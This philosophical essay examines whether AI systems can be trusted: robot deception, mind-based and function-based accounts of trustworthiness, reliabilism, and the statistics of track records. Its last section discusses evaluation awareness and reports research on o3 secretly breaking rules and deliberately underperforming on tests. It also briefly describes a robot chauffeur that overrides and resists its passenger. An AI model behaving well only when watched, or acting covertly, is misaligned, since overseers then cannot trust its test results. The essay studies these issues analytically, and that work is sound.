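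Danaher begins with his partner, who can't feel his love for her and so has to judge it by what he does. He thinks facts about the brain shouldn't override behaviour, and gives the example of people who lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave more or less like anyone else. We don't conclude that their feelings are fake. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), he adds that neuroscientists usually learn which brain activity goes with pleasure by asking people in a scanner what they feel, so brain evidence itself depends on behaviour. This is true. Researchers who have calibrated a scan on honest volunteers might still use it to catch someone who is faking, but nobody has calibrated one for androids.

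Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception:

- External state deception is misleading someone about the outside world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment.
- Superficial state deception is signalling a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks.
- Hidden state deception is concealing a capacity or state that it has. For example, a robot may turn its eyes away from you while a concealed camera goes on filming.

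Critics such as the sociologist Sherry Turkle worry most about robots that signal feelings they don't have. She writes that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love." Danaher replies that such signals usually aren't deceptive if the rest of the robot's behaviour fits them. He worries much more about concealment. Following the philosopher Avishai Margalit, he thinks of betrayal as destroying a "thick" relationship, one with a shared history and a sense of belonging. He thinks a robot companion could have such a relationship with its user, though a robot that makes coffee probably couldn't. In his view, a companion with a secret camera would betray that relationship. He also recommends asking whose purposes the robot's signals serve.

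On this view, the patient should mind more if she learns that the clinic's assistant forwards her letters to an insurer than if she learns that it feels nothing when it sends its sympathy. That seems right, but Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that a robot's appearance can create false beliefs even if nobody intends it to, and that this is wrong when it leads to harm. A lonely user who gives up her friends for an AI companion that can't care about her may suffer such harm even if nothing is hidden from her.

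Learning why a robot behaves as it does can also weaken its behaviour as evidence. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020) argues that the strongest version of the theory relies on inference to the best explanation, under which we should believe that a robot cares if its caring best explains what it does. If you learn that a company trained the robot to act affectionately because affection sells subscriptions, you have a rival explanation, which at least partly undercuts your belief that it cares. Danaher could answer that evolution explains human affection without making it fake. He could add that a robot that turned cold when you cancelled would fail his test of consistency, though you would find this out only when you tried to cancel.

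### What an argument about computers should change

The discovery that a trait is absent may come from a philosophical argument rather than a scan. Agar imagines a new argument, Q, whose conclusion is that no computer can think. He says that anyone deciding how to treat a machine should first ask how much Q adds to what she already knew. Q may be only a tidier version of John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980, according to which a computer could produce all the behaviour of an intelligent human without thinking. If so, she should become only slightly more confident that computers can't think. She should also allow for disagreement among competent philosophers, so even if Q persuades her, she might be only 70% confident in its conclusion.

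What she should do depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Agar describes a researcher who wants to dismantle Alex, a machine that converses like a human and seems to want to go on existing. If the researcher is 70% confident in Q, there is a 30% chance that dismantling Alex is morally like murder. Agar compares this with a chef who poisons three of ten plates of pasta and serves a customer one at random. With Sam, the danger is wrongly believing that there is a mind. Someone who is 70% sure that Sam has one might still spend her life with something that could never love her. Uncertainty about minds is therefore a reason to be careful both about harming machines and about relying on them for love.

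Neither reason for caution applies much to the patient's letter. If she expects the assistant to find the right mailbox because it has found it every day this year, Q gives her no reason to expect it to fail on Thursday. She might stop thinking it could betray her, if she ever did. She would need to know more if she expected it to behave well because she thought it understood her and cared.

### When the old explanation was wrong

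There is a serious objection to the claim that learning a trait is absent can change nothing. We use traits to explain what people have done and to predict what they will do. If the trait was never there, the explanation was false and any prediction based on it is in doubt, even though the past conduct was real.

Suppose the man at the desk has handled twenty of the patient's letters and all of them arrived on time. She doesn't know about the tube, so she credits his honesty. Her inference looks strong because a receptionist who keeps his word only 70% of the time would manage twenty in a row about once in 1,250 tries. But the tube would deliver twenty in a row on time about 36% of the time, whoever was at the desk. When she learns about the tube and his dishonesty, she can still use the twenty deliveries as evidence of the tube's reliability.

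This matters as soon as something changes. Suppose the tube is out of order one day in five, and the man then carries the letters himself. When the patient thought it 90% likely that he was honest, she should have expected about 95% of her letters to arrive on time. Now that she knows he isn't, she should expect 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The tube also doesn't affect whether he gossips. If the original figures apply to keeping secrets as well, her estimate for that falls from 95.2% to 70%.

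The objection is right about new situations. Learning that a trait is absent leaves a forecast unchanged only where something else causes the behaviour and the truster has reason to think that cause will continue. Stella's pupils can still rely on her for anything in the textbook, but if someone asks about a fossil found last week, she may answer from her faith. Bertha's reports about deer are no guide to her reports about trains. If her first lesion healed and the surgeon's alteration remained, she would recognise a horse and call it a deer. Restoring one of her normal abilities would therefore make her less reliable, and nobody could predict that from her record alone.

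But the objection applies only to traits that the truster used to explain something. If the patient never attributed the assistant's good filing to feelings, she loses no explanation when she learns that it has no feelings. Sam is a harder case. You may have expected Sam to sit with you in hospital because people do that for those they love. If you learn that Sam doesn't love you, that expectation loses its basis, although it may still be correct. Semler's moral agents would respond, without feeling anything, to the reasons that move a good friend, and Sam might be like them. If situationists are right, we often explain other people's conduct wrongly too, but still predict it fairly well in familiar settings.

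A truster who learns that a trait is absent can often narrow her trust without ending it. The patient could let the man keep sending letters by tube, ask the nurse to carry them when the tube breaks, and make sure he receives only sealed envelopes.

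## Can an AI system be trusted if it has no mind?

If the man at the desk turns out to be dishonest, the patient has learned that his motives are worse than she thought. The clinic's AI assistant, which has her other copy of the letter, may not have motives at all. Some philosophers conclude that she can rely on the assistant but can't trust it, however well it handles her letter. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, who disagree, state the argument roughly like this:

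1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill towards the truster, or keeps its moral obligations to her.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

If the argument is sound, calling a program either trustworthy or untrustworthy is a mistake, like giving a number a colour. A swindler is untrustworthy because he has bad motives, but a program would have no motives. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the European Union expert group on AI that published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and he called the idea behind them "conceptual nonsense".

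A critic can deny either premise. Someone who accepts the conclusion can say that people who seem to trust an AI system really trust those who make and test it.

### Ryan and Hatherley

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) objects to the expert group's claim that people should trust the technology itself as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan breaks trust into five parts: the truster is confident that the other party will do something, believes it is competent to do it, is vulnerable to what it does, may feel betrayed if it fails, and thinks it acts from goodwill or a commitment to her.

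Ryan accepts that AI can meet the first three conditions. Passengers can be confident in a self-driving car and are certainly vulnerable to it, and making the car competent is an engineering problem. But he thinks AI fails the other two. He says engineers may give a system motivational states, but it can't consciously feel anything about what it does, so nothing matters to it and it can't be moved by anyone's dependence on it. He also thinks it can't have a normative commitment, because it would have to understand what others expect and be an appropriate subject of blame. People can still predict that the system will perform, which Ryan calls reliance.

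He supports this with an example from Herman Tavani, who imagines riding in an autonomous car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital quickly, so he tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take the wheel. Tavani feels let down, but admits it would be unfair to say that the robot betrayed him, since its program left it no free choice. Ryan agrees and adds that only full moral agents can betray anyone. But the example is less clear than he suggests, because a human chauffeur who refused to run a red light would have had a good reason, and so might not have betrayed Tavani either. A better test would be a chauffeur who delayed the trip without a good reason, such as by stopping to eat.

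Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, makes a similar argument about medicine. His example of trust is a man in chronic pain who makes an appointment with the doctor who has treated him for 15 years. He considers several accounts of what makes this more than reliance, including goodwill, Hardin's encapsulated interest and obligation, and finds that AI meets none of them. Hardin wrote that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to find out his interests and serve them. On obligation, if a program's wrong diagnosis leads to an avoidable death, people look to blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital rather than the program. Hatherley concludes that we can no more trust an AI system than we can trust the sun to rise.

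He worries that patients may come to depend on something they can't trust. As long as a program is one more instrument, like a stethoscope, the patient can trust the doctor who interprets it. But if programs become better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors ought to defer to them. Patients already depend on pathologists they never meet, and still trust their doctor to know when to accept a pathologist's report. This only partly answers his worry, because pathologists are people with obligations of their own.

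### Ropes, calendars and the ground

Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* starts from climbers, who talk about trusting their ropes. This example makes the first premise less obvious than it seems when the only examples of trust are doctors and friends. On Nguyen's account, to trust something to do a job is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. This attitude has two layers: a disposition to accept straight away that the thing will work, and a disposition to turn aside questions about whether it will. Strong enough evidence can still make the truster reconsider.

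A beginner halfway up a wall may have read that modern ropes do not break in normal use, but she keeps worrying about her rope even though her life already depends on it. Nguyen says that the beginner relies on the rope but doesn't yet trust it. The climbing teacher Arno Ilgner has such beginners climb slightly above their last anchor and jump off repeatedly, until falling bores them and they can think about the climb. Similarly, Nguyen trusts the calendar on his phone because he goes to the appointments it lists and assumes he is free when it lists none.

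He also describes how his driving changed after another driver lost control and hit his car head-on. His opinion of the average driver's goodwill did not change, and he relied on other drivers as much as before. But he could no longer drive without constantly watching them for danger. This is good evidence that ceasing to question is a separate attitude from thinking well of someone's motives.

It is harder to see how a rope could betray anyone. Nguyen compares it with our own memory and hands, which people say have betrayed them when they fail, although a memory can't make promises. He argues that we build such things into the way we think and act, so when one fails, it feels as if part of us has stopped cooperating. This would explain why a collapsing bookshelf is only annoying, while a sudden steering failure in a car is worse. Nguyen concludes that trust in people and trust in objects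 are two forms of the same thing, because both extend what we can do, though he doesn't claim that ropes deserve moral criticism.

A sceptic could accept all this and say that Nguyen has described a different attitude. Baier used Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his walk, as an example of people who merely rely on someone. If they did so without a second thought, they would trust him in Nguyen's sense. And someone who tells a friend a secret, then lies awake wondering whether the friend will keep it, may trust the friend in Baier's sense but hardly in Nguyen's. Nguyen can accept both results, since he offers his account as an addition to the older ones. But then he has shown only that there is another kind of trust, which people often have towards machines and which doesn't require the machine to have any psychological traits. The first premise may still be true of the kind that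 Ryan and Hatherley had in mind.

If the patient uploads her letter and forgets about it, she trusts the assistant in this second sense. She needs no opinion about whether it has a mind, and learning that it has none would not by itself give her a reason to start checking. But she does need a reason not to check. A climber has one if she knows her rope's history. It is harder to have one for software, because its makers can change how it works without telling anyone. Nguyen gives the example of Google Search, which directs people's attention and which Google could change without their noticing. He thinks there is a new kind of gullible person, who quickly builds every new technology into her life without considering what she is letting in.

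Mark Coeckelbergh also denies that trust requires the right inner states. Ryan reports his view that machines may not meet the criteria for trust but can still give rise to "quasi trust" if they appear to us as something like another person. This probably explains how people come to trust a talking program. But that appearance is weak evidence of how the program will behave, and Ryan calls such trust misplaced.

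### If we can't trust machines, can we distrust them?

Some philosophers think we should decide how widely to apply the word "trust" by asking which concept would serve us best, an approach called conceptual engineering. By that test, the sceptical argument has a drawback, because it implies that programs are the wrong sort of thing to distrust as well as to trust. On Hawley's account, for instance, distrust also presupposes a commitment, so if programs have none, the patient can only decline to rely on the assistant. But people who have to use technology they can't understand, from companies whose aims may differ from theirs, could find a stronger attitude useful. By saying that they distrust a program, they tell its designers that they expect it to meet a standard.

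Ryan fears the opposite effect. If people call AI trustworthy, they may come to think that it cares about them, and companies may find it easier to shift blame onto their products. Both are predictions about how people would behave, and both could be correct. The sceptic can also say that people can still distrust the company, which covers most cases but not all. The patient might think well of the company and the clinic but still be wary of this program because it sent two of her messages to the wrong doctor last month. On Nguyen's account, she distrusts the program if she keeps questioning whether it will work, which seems a natural way to describe her attitude.

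Zanotti and colleagues recommend two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI systems, with a common core. They think that accounts based on motives make "trustworthy AI" meaningless, while accounts based only on performance make it hard to distinguish from "reliable AI". In a performance-based account by Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, a physician first relies on a medical program while learning how well it performs, and comes to trust it when she stops gathering information about its abilities. Zanotti and colleagues want "trustworthy" to also cover the ethics of how people design and use a system. Suppose the clinic's assistant delivers every letter on time, but its makers have set it to keep copies for advertisers. It would be natural to call it reliable but not trustworthy.

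The proposal gives the phrase a use, but a sceptic will point out that people made the ethical choices in this example, since the makers decided to keep copies. On Philip Nickel's account of trust in medical AI, a doctor can trust a program by giving it discretion over something that matters and expecting it to serve its proper purpose. If the program fails, though, any blame belongs to its designers. This fits the way people talk about medical devices, but it means accepting that we can trust one thing and blame another, which Baier's account of betrayal doesn't allow.

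### Obligations that come from a function

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, hold that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and that having obligations does not require a mind. A heart has the function of pumping blood, so there are facts about what it should do even though it has no mind. AI systems have functions too. *Beyond the algorithm*, which discusses Kelp and Simion's theory, explains that these functions come either from what the designers intended or from a history of successful performance. On their view, the more strongly an AI system is disposed to perform its function as it should, the more trustworthy it is. The obligation applies only in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody has installed is not violating it.

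Fei Song objected that on this theory AI systems could betray us. Kelp and Simion do not find that absurd. They say betrayal differs from disappointment in that the truster was entitled to a normative expectation, and the norms that govern an AI system entitle her to one. They add that people speak of trusting a well-maintained car and distrusting a neighbour's old car that hasn't passed a safety test in years, and that a theory that rules out such trust has to explain why everyone who talks this way is mistaken.

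But "should" seems to have two senses here. If a man's heart stops, it has not done what it should, but it has not wronged him, as his doctor would if she ignored his symptoms. When the patient says that the assistant should have found the right mailbox, she may mean only that it is faulty. Kelp and Simion have shown that machines, unlike the sun, can fall short of a standard, but the sceptic disputes whether falling short of it can amount to betrayal.

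Another problem is that a system's function may not be good for the people who use it. Carter and Rune Nyrup raised this objection, and Carter's example is YouTube's recommender system. Suppose it fulfils its function of keeping people watching, but spreads conspiracy theories in the process. Kelp and Simion reply that it is then trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not preventing conspiracy theories or doing what is morally right. By the same reasoning, an assistant built to steer travellers towards the airlines that pay its makers would be trustworthy at steering them. Their answer is consistent, but before the patient can use the theory, she has to find out what the clinic's assistant is for and whether that includes keeping her letter private.

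### Beliefs, desires and feelings

Zanotti and colleagues assume that current AI systems lack motives and will, since systems with full moral agency are still a conjecture. Ryan limits his argument to "narrow" AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, such as detecting insurance fraud. The assumption is less obvious for language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and can answer requests in ordinary language. Suppose the assistant finds that the patient's doctor is away on Thursday. It writes to ask whether the colleague covering for her may see the letter, and waits for an answer. The easiest description is that the assistant believes the doctor is away and wants to keep the letter private.

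Whether an AI system literally has beliefs and desires depends on what beliefs and desires are. On one type of theory, a belief is a state that evidence produces and that combines with desires to guide action. On another, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it will do by attributing beliefs to it. Neither type of theory requires a brain or mentions feelings. If either is right, we have to investigate whether a particular program has beliefs, and can't rule it out just because it is a program.

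Many arguments against minds in language models try to explain away the appearance of a mind. One is that a language model only predicts the next word. But that describes the task the model was trained on, and doing the task well might require keeping track of things such as where a character in a story is. One could equally say that a person's neurons only pass on signals, yet people have beliefs. The argument needs a further reason why a system that predicts words can't also have beliefs.

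Another argument is that the model learned from text written by people with minds, so it would talk about caring whether or not it cared. This is a good reason to give little weight to what the model says about itself, but it doesn't show that the model cares about nothing (Pollock calls this kind of argument an undercutting defeater). It also has less force against evidence from what the model does in situations its training text didn't cover.

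A third argument is that an assistant may behave too inconsistently to have beliefs. If it protects the letter when the patient writes "confidential" but sends it to the whole office when she writes "please keep this to yourself", it is hard to maintain that it ever believed the letter was private. A defender could reply that people are inconsistent too, as the studies of dimes and lawn mowers suggest, and that we still credit them with beliefs. This reply works for small lapses, but the more often a change of wording changes what the assistant does, the less useful it is to describe it as believing anything.

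These replies make it reasonable to leave open whether language models have beliefs or desires, but they don't prove that they do, and they concern beliefs and desires only in the sense that doesn't involve experience. They still challenge Hatherley's claim that AI systems "lack motivation entirely". They challenge Ryan's view much less, because he already allows that a program might have motivational states but denies that it can feel anything, and therefore that it can care.

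His argument then depends on whether caring requires feeling. If it does, and McClelland is right that we can't tell whether an advanced AI system would be conscious, we also couldn't tell whether such a system cared. If caring about someone only means giving weight to her interests, agents like Semler's, which respond to moral reasons without experiencing anything, might be able to care. But the assistant might want the letter delivered without caring about the patient, just as a chess program might want to win without caring about its opponent.

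Commitment and responsibility need separate arguments as well. Ryan says that a trustee must understand what others expect of it, be free to refuse if the request is immoral, and be open to blame. A language model can refuse a request and apologise for a mistake, but proof that it had beliefs wouldn't settle whether this amounts to answering for what it did. Zanotti and colleagues mention that Georg Starke and colleagues think trustworthiness requires some kind of intentionality, but weaken the concept of intention enough for machines to qualify. The patient learns less from being told that a machine meets the weaker concept, because it is easier to meet.

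It also isn't obvious that the patient should hope the assistant has desires. A rope cannot want to drop anyone, but an assistant with desires could have the wrong ones, and she would have to wonder about them as she does about the desires of the man at the desk. Showing that AI systems have minds would show that they could be either trustworthy or untrustworthy in the sceptic's sense.

### Trusting the people behind the system

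Sanford Goldberg, whose view Nguyen discusses, thinks that when a phone lets us down, we are holding its designers to account. If the same is true of AI, the patient doesn't have to settle anything about the assistant's mind, because she is trusting the company that built it, the people who tested it and the clinic that installed it, all of whom can have motives and commitments. Ryan accepts this kind of trust. He says eBay's users trust the company to protect them from fraud and merely rely on its algorithms to show them interesting products. Song similarly proposes that we trust the whole network around an AI system, as long as the parts that can have goodwill are trustworthy and the other parts are reliable.

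Kelp and Simion have two objections to Song. First, saying that a network betrayed you is about as odd as saying that a program did. Second, a network can treat a group of people unjustly even though everyone in it means well and every machine in it works. Members of that group would be wrong to trust the network, but Song's conditions imply that they should. The second objection seems right. A clinic could have kind staff, a careful supplier and a working program, and still regularly lose the letters of patients whose names are too long for the booking form.

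Nguyen doubts that trusting an object always means trusting its makers. A climber with an old rope wants to know whether it will still hold after years of use, and she can't learn that from the manufacturer's good intentions. The clinic's assistant is similar, since the clinic may have changed its settings or connected it to an outdated staff list. Nguyen also points out that the people who build machine-learning systems often don't understand how those systems work internally.

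This is a problem for the idea that trust in AI is trust in its makers. We normally trust people to do things that are in their control. If the developers can't predict what the assistant will do with an unusual request, it is hard to see how they could promise that it will do the right thing. Andreas Matthias has argued that nobody controls learning machines well enough to be responsible for what the machines do. Ryan answers that makers who release such a system remain responsible for it. He says it would be absurd for a car manufacturer to blame a crash on the car's own decisions. He adds that if manufacturers could shift the blame this way, they would probably develop their cars faster and less safely.

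Ryan's answer is convincing about who should pay for the damage, but it gives less reason to think that anyone has betrayed the patient. Suppose the company tested the assistant thoroughly, warned the clinic about its known faults, and did not foresee that it would send her diagnosis to a supplier. She might be entitled to compensation, but she would have no more reason to feel betrayed than if the man at the desk had broken his leg on the stairs. She would have good reason to feel betrayed if the company had seen the fault in testing and kept quiet.

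The patient can trust the assistant's makers even if they can't predict what it will do. She can trust them to test it honestly, to say what they don't know, to keep it away from tasks it hasn't been tested on, and to fix or withdraw it when it goes wrong. Drug companies are in a similar position when they sell a medicine without fully understanding how it works. But she still can't be sure that her letter will go to the right place, because an honest company may report that its program misdirects one letter in fifty.

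### The word and the decision

Suppose the patient asks two friends for advice, one who agrees with Ryan that she can't trust the assistant and one who agrees with Nguyen that she can. Both have read the same test results, which show that the assistant delivers 98% of letters to the right mailbox. They could still give her the same advice about Thursday, such as to upload the letter and ring the doctor's office on Wednesday to check. Much of the dispute about whether AI can be trusted is likewise about what to call an attitude like hers, which doesn't affect how likely the letter is to arrive.

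Kelp and Simion say that AI is already much better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and that people who don't trust it may refuse to rely on it and be worse off. They therefore want a theory that allows trust in AI to be rational. Their concern about patients is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the theory is true. Someone who accepts the sceptical argument can still tell a patient that the program misses fewer tumours than her doctor does and that she should use it. Calling the program trustworthy may make her more willing to listen, but the word would be just as persuasive for a program that missed more tumours.

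The dispute has more substance when a person wants more than the result. Hatherley's patient with chronic pain wants relief, and he may also want someone to treat him who cares whether he gets it. A program that chose his medicine better than his doctor could relieve his pain without caring about him. If he asks whether he should trust it, he may be asking whether it will relieve his pain or whether it cares, and test results help answer only the first question.

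## Can a record of good behaviour replace knowledge of an AI system's mind?

The patient can't find out whether the clinic's assistant cares about her letter, but she may be able to find out how many letters it has handled and how many went astray. People take medicines and use lifts on evidence like this, usually without knowing how they work. With an AI system, though, even its makers may not know how it works, and it may behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it.

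### Believing results that nobody can follow

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends this kind of reliance for computer simulations in science. It starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea that a process is opaque to someone who doesn't know every step that matters to whether its result is justified. Some processes are opaque to everyone because no human could access and check every step. An engineer who knows her computer's circuits could account for everything it does to print "hello world", but not for everything it does in a large simulation. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) makes the same point about deep neural networks, the technology behind language models, since nobody can stop one halfway through and say what state the whole network is in.

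Durán and Formanek propose a theory called computational reliabilism, which says that a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The scientist doesn't have to follow the steps that produced the result. If people had to do that, nobody could justifiably believe a weather forecast. Durán and Formanek adapted the theory from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck.

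Goldman's theory doesn't require the drinker to show that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek ask more of scientists, who must have reasons to think their ways of checking a simulation are reliable too. Suppose a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated starts by placing households at random. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, researchers can't trust the results, however carefully they built the rest. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

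A history of successes and failures is only one of the four sources of evidence that Durán and Formanek describe. Scientists can also check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can compare simulations built in different ways, as one team did with two models of an epidemic. One model represented individual Italians and their contacts, and the other divided the population into the cells of a grid. If such different models give the same result, it is less likely to be a quirk of either. The fourth is expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own.

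Durán and Pozzi apply the theory to AI, and one of their examples shows why a good record may not be enough. Researchers reported that a neural network could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces with about 95% accuracy. Durán and Pozzi accept that the network could be called reliable based on that figure, but say that a judge could not trust it. *Beyond transparency* (2025) goes further and argues that computational reliabilism would count the network as unreliable. This makes sense if reliability also depends on good science and open criticism, as the theory says. No sound science connects the curve of someone's mouth with crime, and the network might have learned an accidental difference between the two sets of photographs, in which case a court could infer very little about a new defendant from its accuracy.

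An alternative to relying on a program's record is to look inside it. People usually need a second program to interpret the first, and they then need a reason to trust the second. Durán and Pozzi call this the transparency regress. Inspection can still be useful, since the second program can be simpler or better tested than the first, but it also depends partly on a track record.

Durán and Pozzi also raise two objections to computational reliabilism. A program that is nearly always right about cancer still counts as reliable after it tells a patient with a tumour that she is healthy. And people seldom have all the relevant evidence, so they may give too much weight to the few indicators they have.

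Reliability also depends on which cases people count. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that for this reason computational reliabilism can't yet settle whether to follow a doctor or a program when they disagree. Suppose the clinic's assistant misdirects one letter in 50 and the man at the desk misdirects one in 30, but the assistant does much worse when two patients share a surname. A patient called Smith would be wise to choose the man. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as providing "defeasible reasons" to use a program's outputs. Learning about the surname problem undercuts that reason for Smith, but not for a patient with an unusual name.

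### The charge of a double standard

Philosophers use the term "black box problem" for the difficulty of seeing how AI systems reach their conclusions. *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* links it to growing concern about whether such systems are trustworthy. Mitchell (2025) accepts that nobody can reliably predict modern AI systems or easily examine their decisions afterwards, but argues that this alone should not entirely prevent us from trusting them. He leaves other objections open.

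Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that although some kinds of trust require an explanation, the kinds appropriate for AI don't. In a Philosopher's Zone radio interview, *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), he imagines finding an alien device in a field that is very good at suggesting recipes you like. Even if no one could ever explain it, you could reasonably rely on it after using it for long enough. You could even reasonably stop questioning it, which is how Nguyen's climbers trust their ropes. Similarly, doctors can measure how often a program's diagnoses are correct, and whether it does as well in Australia as in America, without examining how it works inside.

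Baron thinks trust in someone's goodwill is different. If you trust a friend to feed your cat because she cares about you, you need some understanding of why she does it. The same would be true of an AI system, but he thinks it is a mistake to expect goodwill from present systems because they don't have the necessary minds. That claim about minds is disputed, but the patient needs only the part of his argument about recipes and diagnoses, which doesn't depend on it.

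The philosopher Ning Fan replied that opacity disqualifies AI systems as objects of trust. Robertson argued in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025) that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Baron thinks explanations are useful for purposes other than trust. If a government demands money from someone because a program calculated that she owes it, she needs to know the reasons in order to challenge the demand. The program's excellent record wouldn't help her show that it was wrong in her case.

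The sharpest opposition to relying on opaque AI systems comes from the philosophy of science. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the widely held view that scientists have to trust colleagues whose work they can't check. On this view, the trust is acceptable because colleagues can take responsibility for their work, and because peer review and other institutions keep some control over them. Scientists may also use an instrument they don't understand if somebody else understands it and takes responsibility for it. Nobody understands an opaque AI system well enough to do that, and the system can't take responsibility for itself, so Koskinen calls reliance on it blind.

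The word "blind" seems too strong if the system has passed thorough tests, because a scientist who knows the results has a reason to rely on it. But Koskinen is mainly concerned with who will answer for a mistake, and test results can't settle that.

Peters agrees that scientists need to trust one another but thinks Koskinen overlooks how opaque people are. Her argument requires that someone can explain, when asked, the criteria behind a particular classification, and humans often can't do this either. In an essay for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers point out that people can't directly observe the processes behind their own choices, and often make up plausible reasons afterwards without meaning to mislead. A doctor may sincerely say that she ordered a scan because of the patient's cough, when the real cause was that her previous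 patient had cancer. If we can trust her anyway, it looks like a double standard to refuse to trust a program because its explanations may not match what happened inside it.

The charge is partly fair, because if we could trust only those who can give a true account of their own workings, nobody could trust anyone. But a program and a person with the same record don't necessarily deserve the same trust. If the man at the desk has delivered 1,000 letters, the patient can combine his record with what she knows about people. He probably gets careless when he is tired, and a new font on the envelopes probably won't make him start sending letters to the wrong hospital. Situationists would warn her not to overestimate this knowledge, but she has much less of it about a language model. Chater and Myers accept that people can draw on a shared evolutionary history and similar experiences to interpret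 one another.

Chater and Myers advise treating an AI system as we treat people, by asking it for reasons, checking its answers against each other and asking what it would do if the facts were different. The clinic could ask the assistant who may see a letter marked "confidential", then ask again about one marked "private". Such questions could expose much confusion, but Chater and Myers warn that a capable system might pass all these checks and still be unreliable or deceptive.

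### What a thousand successes prove

Suppose the clinic checks 1,000 letters that the assistant has handled and finds that every one reached the right doctor. If the assistant's true failure rate were 1%, it would manage this only about once in 23,000 tries. If the rate were 0.3%, it would manage it about 5% of the time, because

0.997^1,000 ≈ 5%.

If the failure rate were higher than 0.3%, the clinic would have had a better than 95% chance of finding at least one failure, so statisticians would call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on the rate.

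This is good evidence, but it doesn't show that the assistant never fails. An assistant that misdirects one letter in 1,000 would still get through 1,000 letters without a mistake about 37% of the time. At a rate of 0.3%, a clinic that sends 50,000 letters a year would misdirect 150 of them. To bring the bound down to 0.03%, the clinic would have to check about 10,000 letters and find no mistakes.

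The calculation also assumes that new letters resemble the old ones. If the clinic had checked only letters in English, it would have learned little about letters in Polish. If the supplier updated the assistant last night, the clinic's record covers only the previous version.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that past accuracy alone can't justify believing that a deep learning system is reliable. Developers normally test such a system on new examples from the same source as its training data. Training can produce many systems that do equally well on these tests but behave very differently in use. Unusual cases may also be common overall, even if each kind is rare, because there are so many kinds. Developers can't follow the system's workings, so they often can't tell which of these cases will make it fail.

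Duede thinks that scientists can justifiably rely on deep learning, but that the justification must include more than past accuracy. He contrasts relying on deep learning with relying on instruments such as thermometers, which work by physical processes that scientists understand. A mercury thermometer that has been right on 1,000 mild days will not work at −45°C, because mercury freezes at about −39°C. Scientists know this from physics and could not learn it from another 1,000 mild days of readings.

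He also accepts that opacity doesn't matter where people can check the output independently. The patient can ring the doctor's office to check that a letter arrived, but she has no such check on whether the assistant also copied it to someone who shouldn't have it. Even a thousand safe arrivals would leave her with almost no record of how well the assistant protects her privacy.

### When a system can recognise a test

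New cases can differ from old ones because nobody is checking them. We learn little about an employee's discretion while a manager is watching, and the same may be true of an AI system that can tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Suppose the clinic's assistant is either steady or test-sensitive. A steady assistant behaves well whether or not anyone is testing it, while a test-sensitive one behaves well only when it recognises a test. Before testing, the clinic thinks there is a 5% chance that its assistant is test-sensitive. If a test-sensitive assistant would recognise every test, both kinds would pass every time, so the clinic's estimate should still be 5% after 1,000 passes or a million.

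Test sensitivity can matter more than the statistical bound. If a test-sensitive assistant would mishandle 20% of real letters, the clinic should expect 5% × 20% = 1% of real letters to go wrong. That is more than three times the 0.3% bound from 1,000 clean tests, and more tests of the same kind would not reduce the 1% figure.

Now suppose some tests are realistic enough to go unrecognised, so that a test-sensitive assistant would fail 10% of them. It would pass 50 independent tests only 0.9^50 ≈ 0.5% of the time, while a steady one would always pass. After 50 passes, the probability that the assistant is test-sensitive falls to

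(0.05 × 0.9^50) / (0.05 × 0.9^50 + 0.95) ≈ 0.03%.

Fifty tests of this sort can therefore lower the probability, which a million recognisable ones can't do. But the size of the drop depends heavily on the assumed 10% failure rate. If a test-sensitive assistant would fail only 1% of the tests, 50 passes would leave the probability at about 3.1%. The tests also have to be independent. If the clinic used 50 versions of one scenario, and an assistant that recognised the first would recognise the rest, the 50 passes would count as only one and the probability would be about 4.5%.

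There is evidence that models recognise tests and that this affects their behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of cases before it was trained against such behaviour and in 0.4% afterwards, in tests quite different from the training examples.

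But the models' written reasoning often showed awareness that someone was evaluating them. When the researchers varied this awareness, they found that it made covert actions less common, and they could not rule out that recognising the tests explained part of the improvement. The 0.4% figure may therefore be too low an estimate for ordinary use, although the training may also have made the model better behaved when nobody was testing it. These results don't show that o3 had a settled plan to deceive its testers, because a model could have learned to be more careful in situations that look like tests without having any such plan.

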